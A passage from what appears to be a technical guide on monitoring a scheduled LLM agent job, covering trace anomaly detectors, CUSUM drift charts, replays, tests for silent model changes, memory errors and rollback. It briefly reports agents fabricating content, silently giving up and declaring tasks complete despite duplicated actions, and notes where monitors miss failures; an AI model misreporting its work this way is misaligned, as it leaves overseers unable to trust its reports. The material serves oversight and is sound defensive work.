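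Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, tested both kinds on two multi-agent systems. One answers questions about the stock market, and the other researches and writes documents. They varied the questions, models and instructions, making some instructions deliberately vague, and reduced each trace to 16 features such as the number of steps, tokens and seconds.

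| Detector | What it learns from | Accuracy, stock market | Accuracy, research and writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | Good and bad runs | 98.0% | 94.8% |
| SVDD | Good runs only | 96.5% | 89.6% |
| K-Means | Unlabelled runs | 85.3% | 83.0% |

The labeling rules make the task easier than it sounds. A run counted as anomalous if it left the path an expert expected, contained an error, or called any agent or tool more than once. The numbers of steps and tool calls were among the most important features, so the detectors could partly relearn these rules. Every recall run would also be anomalous under the same rules, because the agent reads 12 feeds with the same tool.

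The failures the detectors missed are closer to the ones a job owner worries about than the ones they caught. XGBoost missed 13 of 438 anomalies in the stock market test, and SVDD missed the same 13 plus three more. Pathak and colleagues found that the missed runs tended to be short and went off course without a loop or an error.

High accuracy would not prevent false alarms either. Anomalies made up about 62% of the stock market runs. (The paper gives the total as 4,275, but its counts of good and bad runs add up to 4,725.) SVDD's results imply that it flagged about 3% of good runs. If a job failed 1% of the time, fewer than one in four of SVDD's alerts would be real.

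Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, created failed runs by taking successful ones from mathematics, coding, web browsing and other tasks, then having a model insert a fault and continue from there. The faults included bad reasoning, pointless detours and carrying on after the task was finished or had become impossible. This produced 63,484 runs, half of them faulty, with a known position for every fault.

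The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on labelled examples. Its F1, averaged over good and bad runs, rose from 70% to 82%. It also identified the faulty step and roughly what was wrong in 54% of cases, up from 6%. When they left one kind of task out of the training, detection on that task stayed at 83%, but the model located only 38% of its faults. Having seen similar tasks therefore seems to matter more for locating a fault than for detecting one.

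Advani (2026), in *Trajectory Guard*, trained a detector only on good plans, 5,752 in total. It learns which plans suit which tasks and which steps normally follow one another. To test it, Advani had GPT-5 insert one to three steps that did not belong. For example, GPT-5 added a search for new applications to a telecoms plan about roaming charges and a phone upgrade. The detector reached an F1 of 0.88 on one set of plans and 0.94 on another. Advani used artificial faults to choose the detector's threshold, so an owner with no known failures could not copy the whole procedure.

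The same study shows why a single average can hide a fault. When Advani averaged the embeddings of all the steps in a plan, the best standard detector reached an F1 of only 0.69, while flagging every plan would have scored about 0.63. The new detector reads the steps in order, but its F1 fell from 0.96 on plans of two to five steps to 0.87 on plans of eleven or more, and a recall run has more than 40 steps.

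Advani also tried the detector on 3,802 runs from a security test and 184 failure logs from systems with several agents. It caught 86% of the runs and 92% of the logs. Neither collection included good runs, so the results don't show how often the detector raises false alarms, and one that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

### Results on failures that nobody planted

In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) tested a one-class monitor on planted and natural failures. The monitor uses only what an outsider can record, such as the text of each step, the tools used and the timing, so it also works with closed models. On planted faults, it caught 48% to 100% of loops, depending on the system, but at most 20% of cases where the agent received the wrong document.

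On natural failures, the monitor ranked runs no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.31 to 0.42, though the exact figures are uncertain because there were few such failures. The monitor caught one of three fabrications. A five-line check for an unfinished last step caught all seven runs in which the agent had silently given up.

In another comparison, checks with fixed rules did better than the monitor. One check recalculated the total in the agent's answer from its tool results and caught 60% of failures. Adding a check that the agent had made every required call raised this to 96%, with no false alarms on 63 good runs. On the same runs, the monitor caught 54% of failures and wrongly flagged 17% of good runs. These tasks had totals that code could recalculate, but many written reports have no such totals.

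The monitor also needed a baseline from the same model as the job. When the baseline came from one model and the runs from another, it flagged 75% of good runs and its AUROC was 0.527. A new baseline raised the AUROC to 0.885. An owner who switches models should expect to collect trusted runs again before relying on this kind of score.

A wrong argument in an otherwise valid call is especially hard to detect. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tested a monitor by corrupting 374 calls while keeping them valid. One layer of the monitor flagged 3.2% of the corrupted runs and 3.5% of uncorrupted runs of the same tasks.

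Supervised training helps detect naturally occurring faults when there are enough labels. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClawBench*, collected 31,264 runs by agents on OpenClaw and checked them for faults such as ignored errors or changes made before the agent had resolved an ambiguity. Of the runs that completed their task, 9% had such a fault. A detector trained on thousands of labelled runs caught 81% of faulty runs, and 66% of its flags were correct. GPT-5.4, without that training, caught the same share but flagged 42% of all runs, and only 29% of its flags were correct.

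A model wrote the labels in *OpenClawBench*, and they matched human verdicts on 280 of 300 runs. This agreement supports the labels less than it seems to, because 275 of the runs were normal, so labelling every run normal would have matched almost as often.

The studies used different measures, so their scores can't be ranked against each other. The table separates them by the kind of failure and the kind of training:

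| Study | Failures | Detector learns from | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TrajAD* | Planted | Good and bad runs | F1 of 82% |
| *Trajectory Guard* | Planted | Good runs, with a threshold from planted faults | F1 of 88% to 94% |
| Pathak and colleagues | Unplanted, labelled by rules | Good runs only (SVDD) | 90% to 96% accuracy |
| *OpenClawBench* | Natural, labelled by a model | Good and bad runs | F1 of 73% |
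| Naagarajan and Streif | Natural, labelled from the database | Good runs only | AUROC of 0.787, or 0.624 without tool errors |
| Dubey | Natural | Good runs only | AUROC of 0.31 to 0.42 |

The last two rows, which have the least encouraging results, most closely match a new scheduled job, because its failures will occur naturally and its owner will have only good runs to learn from.

### One job with changing inputs

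None of these studies follows a single scheduled job as its inputs change from day to day. Yagubyan repeated each task with the same inputs, while the others mixed many different tasks. The retailer can therefore use their results to choose which comparisons to try, but not to estimate the false alarm rate or recall it will get.

The recall job uses the same prompt, tools and format every day, so its good runs should resemble each other more closely than good benchmark runs do, and a missing step or a strange subject should stand out more. Naagarajan and Streif's text score offers a little support for this, since it was higher within the airline tasks and within the retail tasks than across both.

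The short history is a bigger problem for the threshold than for the average. In Naagarajan and Streif's earlier test, the text score fell only from 0.857 with 21 trusted runs to 0.776 with three. But the lowest similarity among 14 digests is an unreliable threshold, especially when the recalls are new every day.

The owner can reduce the effect of changing news by comparing each digest with its own sources as well as with earlier digests. A program could embed the notices the agent received each day and measure how close the digest is to them. A good digest should be closer to today's notices than to yesterday's, while a stale one should be closer to yesterday's. A digest about an invented crisis should be far from both. This design is reasonable but needs testing on the job's old digests first.

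For now, repeated notice numbers and missing steps are clear enough to justify an alert. An unusual embedding is weaker evidence, so it is better used to decide which digests a person reads first.

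## Detecting gradual change and finding its cause

A job can get worse without any single run looking unusual. Suppose feed 7 is working again, and in January the recall agent starts to label a few more notices a day "outside our product range", although the retailer sells those products. The average run drops by about 2.3 rows, or one standard deviation, from 41 to 38.7. Nearly all runs still fall within the single-run limits of about 34 to 48, and the coverage check passes because every skipped notice has a recorded reason. Over a year, the staff would miss about 600 recalls.

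### Adding up small shortfalls

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, detects this kind of decline by keeping a running total of shortfalls. After each run, a program updates the total:

new total = max(0, old total + (average − rows) − k)

Subtracting the allowance k stops ordinary variation from building up. The total can't go below zero, so a few good weeks can't offset a later decline. The chart raises an alarm when the total exceeds a limit, h. To detect a lasting change of one standard deviation, the usual choice is a k of half a standard deviation and an h of five standard deviations. For the recall job, k is then 1.16 rows and h is 11.6 rows.

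Here are ten invented runs from the start of the decline:

| Run | Rows | Shortfall minus k | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 41 | −1.16 | 0 |
| 3 | 36 | 3.84 | 3.84 |
| 4 | 38 | 1.84 | 5.68 |
| 5 | 40 | −0.16 | 5.52 |
| 6 | 37 | 2.84 | 8.36 |
| 7 | 39 | 0.84 | 9.20 |
| 8 | 42 | −2.16 | 7.04 |
| 9 | 36 | 3.84 | 10.88 |
| 10 | 38 | 1.84 | 12.72 |

The alarm comes on the tenth run, although no run has fewer than 36 rows. On the 14 trusted runs, the total never rises above 2.84.

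The chart also gives a rough date for the change. In *Statistical Process Control*, a set of university lecture slides, Bourazas (2026) dates the change to the first run after the chart's last zero, which here is run 3. This estimate is two runs late, but close enough for the owner to know which days to investigate.

An online textbook chapter, *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, compares this chart with fixed limits three standard deviations from the average. The table shows the average number of runs before an alarm:

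| Lasting change in the average | Fixed limits | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 155 | 38 |
| 1 standard deviation | 44 | 10 |
| 2 standard deviations | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 standard deviations | 2.0 | 2.6 |

For the recall job, CUSUM would detect the decline in about two weeks, after a loss of about 24 rows. Fixed limits would take almost nine weeks, and the job would have lost about 100 rows by then.

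Fixed limits detect changes of more than about 2.5 standard deviations sooner, according to *Using ARL (Average Run Length)*, a guide from the statistics software maker JMP. The owner needs both methods because the failed run with 29 rows would raise the total from 0 to only 10.84, just below the alarm limit.

These delays assume that the owner knows the true average. With 14 runs, the estimate is typically off by about 0.6 rows, or a quarter of a standard deviation. If the true average is that much lower than 41, false alarms would occur about every 139 runs instead of every 465, based on JMP's figures. The owner should therefore recalculate the average once there are more trusted runs.

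The figures also hold only if a low run doesn't make the next one more likely to be low. In an example from Bourazas, half of each run's deviation carries over to the next, and the average number of runs between false alarms falls from 200 to 38. The usual remedy is to predict each run from the one before and apply the chart to the prediction errors.

### Comparing two groups of runs

CUSUM tracks one number at a time. A program can detect a change in a number's spread, the mix of categories or the subject of a text by comparing a group of recent runs with a trusted group.

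For numbers, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the value at which the two groups' cumulative shares differ most. Of the ten recent runs above, 7 had 39 rows or fewer, compared with 4 of the 14 trusted runs, a gap of 0.70 − 0.29, or 0.41. With so few runs, the gap would have to reach roughly 0.56 to be significant at the 5% level, so this test misses a decline that CUSUM has already detected. The test is more useful for measurements of individual notices, such as their length, because ten runs contain about 440 notices.

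For categories, a common measure is the population stability index (PSI). For each category, subtract the old share from the new one, then multiply by the natural logarithm of new share/old share. The PSI is the sum of the results. This is the calculation for what the agent did with each notice:

| Result | 14 trusted runs | 10 recent runs | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Became a row | 574 (93.2%) | 386 (87.7%) | 0.003 |
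| Already in the table | 28 (4.5%) | 20 (4.5%) | 0 |
| Outside our product range | 14 (2.3%) | 34 (7.7%) | 0.067 |
| Total | 616 | 440 | 0.070 |

The common rule of thumb that a PSI below 0.1 means no important change is wrong here, because the share of notices the agent rejects has more than tripled. The PSI also ignores how many notices there are. A chi-squared test, which uses the counts, shows that a difference this large would arise at random about 1 time in 7,000 if the notices are independent. The owner should look at each category as well as the total.

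A kernel two-sample test can compare the embeddings of old and new texts. It uses a formula, called the kernel, to score how similar two texts are. The test adds the average similarity within the old group to the average within the new group, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the groups. The result is close to zero if the groups are alike. To judge whether it is unusually large, the program compares it with the results from many random shuffles of the texts between the groups.

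In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared many ways to detect such changes. They altered two sets of images, for example by adding noise or removing part of one category, and varied the sample size from 10 to 10,000. The best approach was to run the images through an existing classifier and apply statistical tests to its outputs. When they tested many numbers separately, they divided the permitted false alarm rate by the number of tests.

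Rabanser and colleagues also point out that data change constantly, often harmlessly. To tell which changes matter, they suggest finding the examples that look most typical of the new data and checking whether the model gets them right. In the recall job, a person could read the 20 notices least like the old ones and check what the agent did with them.

Later work on text only partly supports these tests. In *Detecting covariate drift in text data using document embeddings and dimensionality reduction* (2023), the Kolmogorov–Smirnov and kernel tests both detected drift even when only 10% of the sample had changed, but the kernel test also raised false alarms with one way of representing the text. *Uncovering Drift in Textual Data* (2023) reports that a classifier of shopping-related sentences, followed for about three years, did worse in months with more drift. Neither study tested an agent,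 so the owner should first compare groups of trusted runs with each other to see how often a test raises false alarms.

### Finding the cause by replaying runs

A decline in the row count could have three kinds of cause:

- The world changed. Manufacturers may simply be recalling fewer products.
- A source changed its format. An agency might move the brand name into the description, where the agent overlooks it.
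- The agent changed. It may have a new model, prompt or tool.

The run records are the first place to look, since they may show a new prompt hash or model version near the date when CUSUM estimates the change began. A matching date doesn't prove that the new prompt or model was the cause, because a feed could have changed in the same week.

A replay can separate the effects of a new agent version from the effects of new inputs. The owner takes ten days of stored feeds from before the change and ten days from after it, then runs the old and new versions of the agent on all of them. The tools read the stored responses and write to a copy of the table, so nothing reaches the staff. The prompt should give the original date of each run, or the agent may treat every notice as old. A person also counts how many rows the new inputs should have produced.

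The average results would look something like this:

| Cause | Old agent, old inputs | New agent, old inputs | Old agent, new inputs | New agent, new inputs | Correct number for new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer recalls | 41 | 41 | 38.7 | 38.7 | 38.7 |
| New feed format | 41 | 41 | 38.7 | 38.7 | 41 |
| New agent version | 41 | 38.7 | 41 | 38.7 | 41 |
| New agent version that can't handle a new format | 41 | 41 | 41 | 38.7 | 41 |

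The first two causes give the same results in all four replays, so only the correct number can tell them apart.

Each replay needs repeating because the same agent can give different results on the same inputs. In *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026), a study of agents playing a social game, the model could answer the same prompt differently even at temperature 0, the setting meant to minimise randomness. To measure this variation, the researchers also replayed each saved point in the game unchanged. *ReplayRCA* (2026) similarly compares each altered step with a "placebo", a replay of the agent's original action.

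With three repeats, the recall replay needs 120 runs and would cost about $31 at $0.26 each. If repeated runs on the same inputs typically vary by one row, the two agents' averages on one set of inputs would differ by about a quarter of a row by chance, so a difference of 2.3 rows would be clear. Comparisons between old and new inputs are less precise because the number of recalls varies from day to day.

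If the agent is the cause, the owner can restore the old model, prompt and tools one at a time. Replaying a single decision may also help. Complete reruns can diverge for unrelated reasons, so *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) keeps the earlier steps of a run fixed, changes what the model sees at one point and samples its next action several times. The retailer could replay the decision about one wrongly skipped heater 20 times with each version of the agent, old and new.

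The old agent may be unavailable if the provider has retired its model or changed it without renaming it. The owner can still run the current agent on the old inputs and compare the results with the stored rows. This comparison covers half of the design and is often enough to show that the agent changed.

### Testing for an unannounced model change

A provider can change a model's behaviour without changing the version name in its replies. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that the faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak. An owner can look for such changes by sending the model the same test inputs on a schedule and comparing the answers with earlier ones.

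A model's behaviour can change a lot between versions. In an early study, *Analyzing ChatGPT’s Behavior Shifts Over Time*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 the same questions about whether numbers were prime. Accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, partly because the June version was less willing to reason step by step when asked. The two models had different version names, so the study did not test whether a model's behaviour stays the same under a fixed version name.

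In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) used a kernel two-sample test to check whether a model's outputs follow the same distribution as those of a reference copy. They asked the model to continue 25 short Wikipedia passages, about ten times each, and compared the continuations position by position with the reference copy's. They tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave different distributions of answers from the models Meta had released.

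Newer methods need much shorter answers. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send only the letter "x" and record the probabilities the model assigns to possible first tokens. Over four months, they found 37 suspected changes across 189 services, but no provider confirmed any of them. Only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, return these probabilities.

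Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) avoid that requirement by using "border inputs", prompts for which two first tokens are almost equally likely. A tiny change in the model can make one token much more likely than the other, so an answer that used to vary becomes constant. The researchers found eight lasting changes on 53 services in 23 days. One occurred because the provider had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different one, according to its public log. The method doesn't work where the service hides the start of the model's reasoning.

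*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that adds up evidence over repeated checks, much as CUSUM does. In tests on self-hosted models, four of the five kinds of change triggered an alert at the next check. The fifth, a small change in temperature, took 18 checks to trigger one.

Only one of these tests, from *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), has been run on current models. The 16 models tested included Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. The test has a model choose from short lists, such as letters, numbers or colours, and compares how often it picks each option. It was designed to catch resellers that substitute a cheaper model, but an owner could also use it to compare a service's current answers with its past ones.

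| Study | Test inputs | Cost | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 25 passages, 10 times each | Under $1 a check | Median of 77% of altered models, at a 5% false alarm rate |
| Chauvin and colleagues (probabilities) | The letter "x" | $0.14 a year for hourly checks | AUROC of 0.915 |
| Chauvin and colleagues (border inputs) | 5 tiny prompts, 3 times each | $2.20 a year for hourly checks | AUROC of 0.9 |
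| Leshin and colleagues | 800 short requests | Not given | 4 of 5 kinds of change at the next check |
| Miao and colleagues | 5 choices, 50 times each | $0.003 to $0.048 a check | Over 99.5% of decisions correct, for complete model swaps |

The two AUROC results come from tests on small models that were often altered only slightly, such as by a few steps of extra training. In the first test, the method of Gao and colleagues scored only 0.670, and hourly checks with it would have cost $146 a year. Replacing the whole model with another is much easier to detect.

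The 99.5% figure is also compatible with a 5% false alarm rate, because it averages 16 comparisons for each model and only one of them, the model against itself, can produce a false alarm. At that rate, a check run every weekday would raise 13 false alarms a year. Repeating the check after each alarm, and acting only if the second check also raises one, would reduce this to about one every 18 months if the two results are independent.

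Small changes in settings can also trigger an alarm. Miao and colleagues found that, for some models, even adding a neutral instruction or shortening the output limit often did so. An alarm therefore doesn't prove that the model itself has changed, and the owner has to send the test inputs with exactly the same settings each time.

None of these tests shows whether a change matters to the job. To check that, the owner can run the agent once a week on stored feeds from a trusted day, for which the correct rows are known. Notices about products at the edge of the retailer's range would make good test cases, since a small change in the agent is most likely to affect close decisions. This also works for hosted agents, where the owner may not be able to query the model directly, as long as the test job uses the same settings and writes to a separate table.

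### Errors carried from run to run

Some agents keep notes for later runs, and a wrong note can change how the agent behaves even if its model, prompt and tools stay the same. Suppose the recall agent once misread a heater as industrial equipment and wrote "heaters are outside our product range". It would then skip heaters every day, which could explain the 2.3 missing rows.

*Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) tested how such an error spreads. A model kept a running account, working at each step from a compressed memory of the previous one, and the researchers planted one wrong subtotal at the start. The error spread to later steps, while identical chains of steps without it had no errors. When the memory also held the original figures, the model corrected itself after the first step, but only while those figures fit in the memory. After four steps they still fit in roughly 70% to 75% of chains,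 and after eight steps they fit in none.

Distortions in an agent's memory also seem to last longer than omissions. *MemDoctor* (2026) found that 80% of the distortions planted in an agent's memory were still there at the end of a long dialogue, compared with 65% of omissions. Distortions raised the failure rate by 43 percentage points, and 97% of the wrong answers cited the false record. An answer that cites the agent's memory can therefore look well supported even when it repeats an old mistake.

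These errors were planted, so the results don't show how often agents write wrong notes themselves. Which errors last longest seems to depend on the model. In *When Errors Become Memories* (2026), errors about preferences lasted longest in one small model and errors about plans lasted longest in another.

Deleting the incorrect note may not be enough. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes an error that affects later behaviour from one whose effects the agent records in a new note. In the second case, the recall agent might already have written that "the retailer sells no electrical heating products", and that note would remain after the first was deleted. *KEEPER* (2026) describes a similar problem in agents that repeatedly rewrite one memory, where a false claim can pass from each version to the next.

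The owner should therefore treat the notes as part of the agent's version. The wrapper can save a copy after every run and store its hash in the run record, and the replay can also test the agent without its notes. If the rows return in that test, the saved copies will show when the wrong note first appeared. Each note should also link to the notice or instruction it came from, so a person or program can check it against the original.

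For the recall job, keeping the product range in a file the agent can read but not change would be safer still. The job's checkpoints already record what each run has read, so the agent hardly needs its own notes.

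## Choosing alert levels and handling a flagged run

The recall job now has about ten checks on its schedule, feeds, table, digest and long-term averages. Each makes sense alone, but together they could send more alerts than anyone will read.

### How false alarms add up

Suppose ten independent checks each flag 1% of good runs. A good run passes all ten 90.4% of the time (0.99^10), so together the checks flag 9.6% of good runs. A company with 40 daily jobs would get nearly four false alarms a day.

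If 1% of runs fail and the checks together catch 70% of the failures, then in 10,000 runs they flag 70 failed runs and about 947 good ones, so precision is about 7%. With a false alarm rate of 0.5% per run and the same recall, the checks would flag about 50 good runs, and precision would be 59%. That assumes the owner can cut false alarms without missing more failures, which is often hard.

Published results need the same correction. About 7% of the runs in the test of Advani's classifier were false successes. At a 10% flag rate, the classifier flagged about 5.4% of the good runs, so on a job where only 1% of runs fail, its precision would drop from 50% to about 12%. The other thresholds change in a similar way:

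| Share of runs flagged in the study | Recall | Precision if 7% of runs fail | Precision if 1% fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 72% | 25% |
| 10% | 72% | 50% | 12% |
| 20% | 89% | 31% | 6% |

Even at the study's higher failure rate, Advani calls the classifier "a triage signal, not an autonomous monitor".

Too many alerts can hide real failures. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, point to cybersecurity, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss critical ones.

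### Setting a level for each kind of check

A single broken rule should be enough to raise an alert, because good runs almost never break a rule that the owner has written correctly. Examples of broken rules are an unreadable feed, a missing row or a second digest for the same morning.

Statistical checks should share one false alarm budget. With a budget of 0.5% per run, each of ten checks gets 0.05%. The t-based range for the recall job's row count then widens from about 34–48 to about 30–52, which still flags today's 29 rows but would miss a run with 31. A rank-based test can't flag any run at that level until the job has 1,999 past runs, or nearly eight years of weekdays. It may be better to drop the weakest checks and give the others more of the budget.

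Some scores, such as a judge's rating or a measure of how unusual a run's embedding is, have no threshold that is good enough for an alert. The company can use them to rank the day's 40 runs and have someone read the two most suspicious. This sets a fixed amount of reading rather than a fixed false alarm rate. Scores from different jobs need a common scale, such as each run's rank within its own job's history.

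Checks that take a lot of compute can wait until one that takes little has flagged a run. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic used this approach to reduce the extra compute needed for its harmful-output filters from 23% to about 1%. But the second check never runs on failures that the first one misses. If the first catches 90% of failures and the second confirms 80% of those, the pair catches only 72%.

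### When several checks flag the same run

Today's recall run has fewer rows, fewer tool calls and a lower cost than usual. All three differences come from feed 7, so they count as one piece of evidence. On a morning with few recalls, all three checks would raise false alarms together.

Suppose a check catches 70% of failures and flags 1% of good runs. In 10,000 runs with 100 failures, it flags 70 failed runs and 99 good ones, so a flagged run has a 41% chance of being a failure. If a second, independent check with the same rates also flags the run, the chance rises to 98%. But if the second check always agrees with the first, the chance stays at 41%.

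Most pairs of checks fall between these extremes. Scores from Advani's classifier and best judge had a correlation of 0.41, and combining them raised the AUROC only from 0.834 to 0.855. To confirm a low row count, the owner should look at something that doesn't depend on it, such as the original response from each feed.

### Checking results before anyone sees them

Companies that process data in bulk often use a pattern called write-audit-publish. As AWS describes it, a job writes its results to a private branch of a table, a program checks them there, and only results that pass move to the main branch, where users can see them.

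In AWS's example, a home monitoring system records room temperatures, and a rule allows values between −10 and 50°C. Faulty readings put the living room at around 100°C for 17 minutes. The check finds these readings in the private branch and the job removes them, so users never see them on the chart.

The main drawback is that good results are delayed too. AWS also describes a faster method, the dead-letter queue, which sends valid rows straight to users and sets invalid ones aside. It wouldn't have helped today, because all 29 rows are valid. To detect that twelve others are missing, a program has to check the whole run before releasing any of it.

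GitHub's agent system is similar. A separate job validates the structure, limits and authorization of the agent's requests before carrying them out. According to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, another job first scans the output for leaked secrets, malicious code and signs that someone has manipulated the agent through the text it read. None of these checks detects a missing feed, so the owner would have to add that check.

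The recall job could use the pattern as follows:

1. The table writer puts the new rows in a staging table that the staff can't see, and the wrapper saves the digest as a draft.
2. The wrapper checks the sources, the rows and the draft.
3. If they pass, one database transaction copies the rows to the main table and moves the feeds' checkpoints.
4. The wrapper posts the digest.
5. The read-back check confirms that the rows and the digest arrived.

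The checkpoints have to move in the same transaction as the rows. If they moved earlier and the owner then discarded the held rows, no later run would fetch those notices again.

Owners can also use this separation to test a new job. GitHub's *Staged Mode* shows what a workflow would have written, and GitHub suggests adjusting the prompt and repeating the preview until the output looks correct. Google's *Data Processing Pipelines*, a chapter of its guide to running reliable systems, suggests running a new version on the same data as the live one, preventing it from writing to the live system, and comparing the results.

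### Publishing, warning or holding

When a run fails a check, the owner can publish it, publish it with a warning, or hold it. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* bases the need for monitoring on how serious a failure would be, how easily someone could reverse it, and how much freedom the agent has. It lists payments, sent messages and deleted or overwritten data as irreversible. The owner of a scheduled job also has to consider how much harm a delay would cause.

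As a rough rule, holding a flagged run is cheaper on average than releasing it if the chance that it is bad is higher than D/(D + E), where D is the cost of holding a good run and E is the extra cost of releasing a bad one. For a job that pays suppliers, a delay might cost $50 and a wrong payment $5,000, so the threshold would be about 1%. Even checks with 7% precision would then justify holding the payments. If the two costs were equal, the threshold would be 50%, and only the stricter checks, with 59% precision, would justify a hold.

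| Problem | Cost of delay | Cost of error | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recall job can't read one feed | High, because unsafe products stay on sale | Low, if the digest names the missing feed | Publish with a warning |
| The recall digest describes a crisis that no source mentions | Low, if the staff can still read the rows | High, because the staff may act on it | Publish the rows and hold the digest |
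| A payment job's total is twice the usual amount | Low for a few hours | High, because the money may be hard to recover | Hold until someone approves |
| A weekly summary has slightly unusual wording | Low | Low | Publish, and add it to the reading list |

A hold also needs a deadline. The retailer's staff read the digest at 08:00, so holding it until 07:45 doesn't delay them and leaves time to retry feed 7. If the feed is still broken, the wrapper can publish the digest with a first line such as "Feed 7 could not be read today, and about 12 notices may be missing". The payment job should do the opposite and keep the payments on hold if nobody answers by the deadline.

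A run published with a warning must still count as a failure in the monitoring, or nobody may repair the feed. The publishing step must also check every relevant result. In AWS's anomaly detection, for example, an anomaly does not change the data quality score, so a program that checked only the score would publish the run despite the anomaly.

### Undoing a run

Sometimes a failure is discovered only after the output has gone out. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes by how reversible they are. The examples in the last column come from the recall job.

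| Class | Meaning | Default policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act | Read a feed |
| Restorable | The agent can restore the exact earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify | Correct a row in the staging table, after saving the old version |
| Compensable | A further action reaches an acceptable state at a known cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | Order replacement stock that the retailer can return for a fixed fee |
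| Hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | Change who can open the table |
| Irreversible | Nobody can take the action back or make up for it | Never act without approval | Email a warning to customers |

The classes can be hard to apply. One researcher reviewed 148 of the project's draft ratings with help from an AI and agreed with only 75.

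Restoring a backup can also destroy later work. In tests where another edit followed the agent's, restoring the saved file erased the later edit every time. Removing only the agent's change worked when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When both edits had changed the same line, the program left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. These were small, constructed tests, but restoring a backup would erase later edits in any table that people edit during the day.

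To undo a recall run, the owner should therefore delete rows by their identifiers and skip any that the staff have edited since, instead of restoring last night's backup. This is possible only because the run record contains the identifiers. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, calls rollback the rarest capability in this area and points out that a system can't undo an action unless it recorded a way to trace it at the time.

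Deleting a digest doesn't help people who have already read it, so the job should post a correction that says what was wrong. If other programs use the table, Google advises making sure that none of them reads the bad data before someone replaces it.

### Investigating in order

Google writes a set of recovery steps for every alert and links to it from the alert message, so the person who receives it doesn't have to work out where to start. For a scheduled agent job, the steps could be:

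1. Limit the damage. Pause any program that uses the output, keep the run out of the baseline, and save the trace and the source responses before they expire.
2. Check the alert itself. A clock change or a mistyped limit may have caused it.
3. Compare the run with its schedule, its sources, the state of the system and earlier runs, in that order, because an early fault often explains the later ones.
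4. Read the trace if the cause is still unclear.
5. Search older run records for the same fault, to find the first run it affected.
6. Repair the output, then the trigger and whatever hid it.

For today's run, the third step leads the owner to feed 7's error page, so the owner doesn't need to read the trace. Feed 7 delivered its usual notices on Thursday, so only today's run needs repair. The owner collects the twelve missing notices and fixes the feed reader.

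An agent could collect this evidence. GitHub's *Agent Factory*, a list of experimental workflows, includes a Failure Investigator that runs every six hours. But an agent's diagnosis could also be wrong, so a person should compare it with the stored response before changing anything.

### When to run the job again

A rerun helps if the cause was temporary and repeating the work is safe, for example after a timeout while reading a feed. It achieves nothing if the cause, such as an expired password, is still there. It can do harm if nobody knows whether the first run's actions took effect.

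*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested this last case in 25,930 episodes on simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment. When an action had worked but its confirmation was lost, the six strongest models repeated it only 0.5% of the time, because they usually checked first. When the original request was still in progress, they repeated the action 56% of the time because their check found nothing, and then both requests went through.

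When ordinary software automatically retried failed requests without telling the model, the share of episodes in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. The agents declared the task complete in 90% of the episodes with a duplicate action, so their reports gave little warning.

Waiting before the check works if the owner knows how long a request can take. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, waiting two minutes raised the success rate to 99%. With delays of up to two hours, waiting an hour raised it only to 84%.

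An idempotency key is more reliable. The job sends this label with a request, and if the service receives the same label again, it returns the earlier result instead of repeating the action. When Li changed the services so that every action accepted a key, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. Among retries sent while the first request was still in progress, none of the 432 with the original key caused a duplicate, but both with an altered key did.

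*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) builds the key from the agent's name, the type of action, its content and the time period. The content and time period are risky for a scheduled job because either can change in a rerun and produce a new key. The agent may word the same message differently, or a rerun an hour later may fall into another period. The recall job can avoid this by using its existing run and row identifiers.

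Today the job only needs to read feed 7 again and process its notices, since the work on the other eleven feeds is complete.

Rerunning a job until it passes is also a mistake. Suppose the fault persists and the checks catch each bad run 70% of the time, independently. There is then a 66% chance that a bad run will pass within three attempts. The wrapper should allow one automatic rerun and then escalate to a person.

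### Accepting a change without accepting failures

Some flagged runs are the first sign of a legitimate change. Suppose the retailer adds a thirteenth feed with about five notices a day, and the average rises from 41 rows to 46. The old limits of 34 to 48 would flag many good runs. They would also miss a repeat of today's failure, because losing feed 7's 12 rows would leave 34, which is still within the limits.

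Widening the limits would stop the false alarms but make the second problem worse. The owner should keep comparing the original twelve feeds with their old baseline and start a new one for the thirteenth. If a change affects the whole job, such as a new model, the owner may have to start again:

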